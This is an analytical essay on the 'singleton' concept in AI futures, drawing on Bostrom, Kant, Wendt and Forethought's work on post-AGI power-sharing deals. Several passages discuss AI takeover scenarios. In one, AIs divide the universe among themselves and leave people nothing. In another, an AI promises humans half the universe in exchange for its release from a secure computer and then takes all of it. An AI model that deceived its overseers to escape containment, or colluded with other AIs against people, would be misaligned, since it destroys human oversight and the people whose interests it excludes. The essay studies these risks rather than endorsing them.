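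A successor that has taken over everything its makers owned passes all three tests. The individualists have no reason to object, because no members remain whose intentions could explain what it does. It also isn't a plural subject in Gilbert's sense, because the parties to the joint commitment are gone. It is a new individual, much as Dai's robot was after its programmers died.

The successor is one agent only if its makers kept nothing for themselves and gave it a unified goal. Suppose it makes paperclips on odd dates and staples on even ones, melting down the previous day's output because it never considers the two goals together. By Rovane's standard, it would be two agents sharing a machine. A Consensus-1 that only polices a division of space among three AIs is closer to an enforced treaty than to a single agent. A successor that starts out as one agent may also not remain one. If it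 runs on many machines and their goals drift apart, they may disagree about a new case and begin to bargain over it.

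## What this means for the idea of a singleton

A jointly built successor that controlled the whole world would be a singleton, but so would some arrangements that are clearly not a single mind. Bostrom took the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with one member, and used it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Whether negotiating agents become a singleton therefore depends on whether they give final authority to one agency, which could be a parliament as well as a machine.

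### What Bostrom counts as a singleton

A singleton must be able to prevent threats from inside or outside and to control the main features of its domain. Whether an agent can do both depends on who else is within reach. A government that ruled the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent colonies in space could reach it. Two civilizations too far apart ever to affect each other could each be a singleton.

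A world dictatorship and a machine that nobody can resist both clearly fit this definition. Bostrom also included forms whose parts still act for themselves, which is what he meant when he wrote that a singleton "need not be monolithic". In a democratic world republic, for example, people would pursue their own goals and decide, directly or through representatives, what the whole should do. Even a ruling machine might go almost unnoticed in daily life if it only guaranteed security.

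A singleton could also form because all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values. Bostrom was willing to call those values, together with everyone who held them, an agency in a broad sense. But the cultures would have to want the same outcome. Immanuel Kant mocked the harmony between King Francis I of France and the Emperor Charles V, who both wanted Milan. If Alice and Bob each want all the steel for themselves, they have the same values in this sense and will fight over it.

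A moral code might also unite the world if it required people to favour others who follow it. Suppose that everyone meets one random partner a day and that a deal is worth 3 to each side. Followers deal only with followers, so outsiders can deal only with one another, and obeying the code reduces a follower's gains by 1 a day. If a fraction *f* of people follow the code, a follower expects 3*f* − 1 and an outsider expects 3(1 − *f*), so followers do better when *f* is above two thirds. Once everyone follows the code, it survives unless cheats can pass as followers more than two thirds of the time. This arithmetic doesn't depend on what else the code requires, so a cruel code could spread as easily as a kind one. Bostrom would count a code as a singleton only if it prescribed enough to make the whole world act towards common goals, which a ban on theft probably wouldn't.

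Bostrom held that all singletons share one essential property, the ability to solve global coordination problems. They could avoid arms races, for example, or a race to colonize space that uses up the resources the colonists are competing for. They could also steer evolution away from forms of life that nobody would choose. He thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have already grown from bands of hunters to nation states and international institutions.

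An agency with his two powers could solve such problems, but agents might also solve them without creating such an agency. States that reliably kept every treaty could avoid an arms race without any authority above them.

### From negotiation to a singleton

We need four further assumptions to get from binding agreements to Bostrom's two powers, and agents could meet only some of them.

To form a singleton, every agent at the top level has to join, because otherwise the world has more than one agency at that level. In practice this means every agent strong enough to threaten the others, which could be almost everybody if terrible weapons are cheap. Agents may hold out for better terms. Two of three agents may also prefer to share what they can take from the third, as Alice and Bob did when they left Carol with nothing. They might still create a singleton that way, but by force.

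The agreement also has to cover major matters such as territory and taxes, and covering them would give the union the power of control that Bostrom describes. The members can't foresee everything, so they must settle who holds the residual rights of control, as the owners of the power plant and the coal mine had to. If each member keeps those rights over its own affairs, the world still has as many top-level agencies as the agreement has members, but if all the members have given their rights to a court, a vote or a machine, there may be only one.

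An agreement that binds only its signatories won't last long among agents who can replace themselves. Alice could promise never to build a certain weapon and then build a successor that is free to build it. If the promise also binds her successors, it protects the union against threats from inside, which is part of the other power Bostrom attributes to a singleton. The promise could still fail if the successors' goals drifted or they found a weapon its wording didn't cover.

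The rest of that power is the ability to keep out challengers who never signed, such as new AIs or a small group with a new invention. In 2014 Bostrom described how a balance between superintelligent powers might end. Suppose two projects reach superintelligence a few days apart, too close together for the leader to take over. If they then do research thousands or millions of times faster than people can, the leader might finish the next breakthrough within hours, and a lead of a few days would be enough. This advantage would disappear if spying sped up as much as research. Otherwise, the members of a union would have to monitor each other's research, and everyone else's, as well as divide up territory. In his earlier paper, Bostrom expected surveillance and lie detection to make a singleton easier to form, and cryptography to make some kinds harder.

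The power to make unbreakable promises is most useful for binding successors and much less useful against challengers, because a promise can't bind someone who never made it.

### When only two groups remain

Dai noticed another point where the process could stop. Minds that can't build a joint successor, and instead rewrite themselves to share a goal, might need a trusted third party to check that everyone has done so. Suppose there are eight groups of such minds, and they combine in pairs. Other groups can supervise while eight become four and four become two, but nobody is left to supervise the last merger. Trustworthy supervisors might run out sooner, because if three groups remained, the third would have good reason to sabotage a merger of the other two that left it outnumbered.

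In 2014, Bostrom described a way around this problem for rivals trying to unify by treaty. They could create an agency strong enough to enforce the treaty against any of them, and they could trust it if they had all overseen its design. Two groups could do this alone, because each would inspect the new agency rather than rely on an outsider to inspect the other group. Bostrom concluded that an agency able to enforce treaties about its creators' vital security would in effect be a singleton.

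The groups would still have to check that neither had kept anything back. Bostrom imagined a leader who orders her subordinates to build a secret weapon and hide it even from her, then has her memory of the order erased. She would then pass any lie detector test. States could agree to test their leaders regularly, but this would work only if the tests began before anyone had made such arrangements.

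Two groups that can't get past this obstacle might watch each other indefinitely without going to war, each able to do the other serious harm. By Bostrom's definition they would not be a singleton, since each would remain a threat to any joint authority.

### A difference of degree

Other writers use the word more broadly. An entry that Pablo created for the Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia counts humanity as a singleton if it behaves "roughly like a coherent agent". In a forum discussion of space colonization, one participant disliked the concept because the difference between one agent and several seemed to lie mostly in how we imagine a system. Even a single human mind coordinates its parts imperfectly. Another participant suggested saving the concept by calling a future a singleton to the extent that it avoids outcomes nobody wants, or comes close to the Pareto frontier.

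If we accept this broad use of "singleton", agents who negotiate well and can bind themselves already form one, or nearly do. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* contrasts a lasting balance among many AIs with rule by a singleton, but under the broad use that balance would itself become a singleton if the AIs kept good enough treaties. Whether a world counted as a singleton would then depend on how well its powers coordinated rather than how many there were.

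Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, also treats unity as a matter of degree. His "cosmic host" is the being or beings whose preferences and agreements dominate the cosmos, which might include alien civilizations and superintelligences. Its members could be anywhere on a spectrum from conflict to complete unity. They might grow more united by developing similar values or by coordinating, and some might coordinate without ever meeting, by predicting each other's choices. Two civilizations that his earlier paper would have counted as separate singletons could therefore belong to one fairly united host. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea depends on assumptions about how advanced minds reason and what they want, and that these assumptions need better support.

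The broad use makes sense if we mainly care whether agents will waste the universe's resources in a race, since a treaty and a machine could prevent the race equally well. It also narrows some old disagreements. In *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson (2008) warned that people who expect a technology to let the winner take everything may treat one another as enemies in a total war, and so cause one. He pointed out that most conflicts in our society happen within systems of peace and property, where winners rarely do others much harm.

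Yudkowsky answered Hanson the next day in *Singletons Rule OK*. He found a future without a singleton abhorrent, because he expected powerful agents to spend their resources on defence and on seizing whatever was left. But he used "singleton" broadly, to include a federal world government with its own military and a sort of operating system for the galaxy that 80% of the population could vote to change. He also allowed that a good future might need only "certain stable global properties", enough to prevent the race for resources and the worst kinds of cruelty. A system of peace and property that nobody could overturn would qualify. As far as coordination goes, Hanson and Yudkowsky wanted similar things. They might still have disagreed about who could change the rules, which this broad use of the word doesn't specify.

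Reaching the Pareto frontier is a poor test of unity. In the earlier example with two prizes, giving both to Alice is Pareto-optimal, because Bob can gain only at her expense. Two planets too far apart to affect each other also lose nothing by failing to cooperate. By this test, a tyranny, a fair contract and two agents who never interact could all qualify equally as singletons.

### What the broad use hides

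When the world has many governments, people can often escape or correct a bad one. Bostrom noted that if a state adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may emigrate, and reformers have a better society to copy. A bad singleton would lack these protections, although a good one might deliberately preserve a variety of societies. *Singleton*, by Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues, also says that a singleton could allow diversity within strict limits, but that it would remove the choice between ruling systems.

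Suppose each government has a 10% chance of settling on a ruinous system. With only one government, there is a 10% chance that everyone is ruined. With ten that succeed or fail independently, on average one is still ruined, but the chance that all ten are is one in ten billion. People under a ruinous system would therefore almost always have somewhere to flee. But ten governments might also destroy one another in a war, so they offer better protection against total ruin only if the risk of such a war is below about 10%.

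A union can keep some of this protection by letting its members leave. But a powerful member that can leave could also become a threat, so the union would lack one of Bostrom's two powers, the ability to prevent threats to itself, however well its members cooperated. It would still be a singleton in the broad use of the term.

Equally well-coordinated worlds can also divide power very differently. Bostrom lists several ways to count votes on the norms of a cosmic host, including one vote per person, one per civilization and one per joule of free energy. A civilization with few people but most of the energy would have few of the votes under the first rule and most of them under the last.

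Those with nothing to bargain with may have no vote. If three AIs divide the universe among themselves, their agreement can be Pareto-optimal for the three even if it gives people nothing. People could bargain only while an AI needed something from them, such as its release from a secure computer, and only if they could tell whether it would keep its promises. If they would release it whether or not it would keep its word, it could promise them half the universe and then take all of it.

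Much may therefore depend on which values the AIs have by the time they can make binding agreements. One participant in a forum discussion expected competition between early AIs to eliminate any slight concern they had for people, unless they quickly learned to coordinate. Another replied that an AI with such a concern could compete as hard as the rest and act on it once the competition was over. That would work only if people survived the competition.

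### Leagues, unions and world states

Political thinkers have long debated how closely states can unite without becoming a single state. Kant argued in 1795 that reason required states to give up their lawless freedom and form a world republic, much as individuals had formed states. Since states didn't want this, he settled for a league that would keep the peace among its members without ruling them. He also feared that a single power that absorbed the others would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. In 1797 he described a congress of states that its members could dissolve at any time, and contrasted it with the union of American states, whose constitution was meant to be permanent.

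Kant's league could not be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, because it would have no control over taxes and a strong member could leave and start a war. If its members still kept the peace and cooperated on everything else, it would count as a singleton in the broad use of the term.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argued in 1995 that the early United States was neither an ordinary state nor a collection of independent ones. The union handled foreign affairs, but its army was small and the states kept their own militias. Its founders had divided power so that no part, including the central government, could dominate the rest. The union therefore solved many coordination problems without giving anyone the means to crush all opposition. But Americans disagreed about whether a state could leave, and when eleven states tried to in 1860 and 1861, the federal government preserved its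 supremacy only by winning a civil war.

Alexander Wendt, who studies international politics, went further than Kant and argued in 2003 that a world state is inevitable. He thought that increasingly destructive weapons and the struggle to be recognized as equals would eventually lead people and states to accept a common authority over organized violence. Member states could keep much of their autonomy and even their armies, as long as a common structure could command a joint response to threats. Wendt's world state could therefore have both of the powers Bostrom requires of a singleton without being monolithic.

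Wendt expected a world empire founded on conquest to be unstable, because its subjects would keep demanding recognition. But Bostrom suggested that surveillance and mind control might one day prevent any challenge from inside, which could make a singleton permanent whether or not its subjects accepted it.

### Locking in a division

Agreement could make an arrangement permanent too. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers a deal between the United States and China. Suppose each has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive lead, which would give the winner 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Suppose also that each values every tenfold increase in its resources equally. Each would then value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, because 100 is halfway between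 1 and 10,000 in powers of ten. An even split would give each 5,000.

This opportunity shrinks as they learn who is likely to win. Once one side's chance of winning passes about 92%, it prefers the gamble to an even split, and a side certain of winning has no selfish reason to share anything. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also warns that agreements to share power after very advanced AI arrives are feasible only if people work on them beforehand.

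The two countries might enforce their deal by growing in step, each watching the other and ready to retaliate against small violations. Or they could build a joint military force, run by AIs bound to uphold the deal. They might also merge some of their functions, as members of the European Union did with trade policy and, in many cases, currencies. Each country could end up with 5,000 units under any of these methods. But countries that grow in step have no authority above them, while a joint force able to defeat either country would be a singleton by the reasoning Bostrom applied to treaties.

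Forethought favours such deals partly because they would preserve more than one system of values, so people could compare the systems and those with different values could trade with each other. A joint force might protect this variety better than a fragile balance would, if it kept to its terms. A world with a singleton could therefore be more diverse than one in which two powers compete until one wins.

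The parties might still regret what they had agreed. They could limit the deal to resources they expect to use within about 20 years, and negotiate again towards the end. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would turn out to be. A time limit limits the harm from a mistake, but whichever side has grown stronger can demand more at the next negotiation, so both have a reason to race to grow stronger before the deadline.

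They could instead let an AI cancel the deal later if signing it had been unwise given what they knew at the time. This would not help someone who lost a fair bet, just as a homeowner whose house never burns down can't ask for the insurance premium back. A court might enforce the AI's decision on a deal between private individuals. If the deal were between the two strongest powers, the joint force would have to carry out the decision. The force's designers would need to include the cancellation clause from the start, because neither country could add it later without the force's cooperation.
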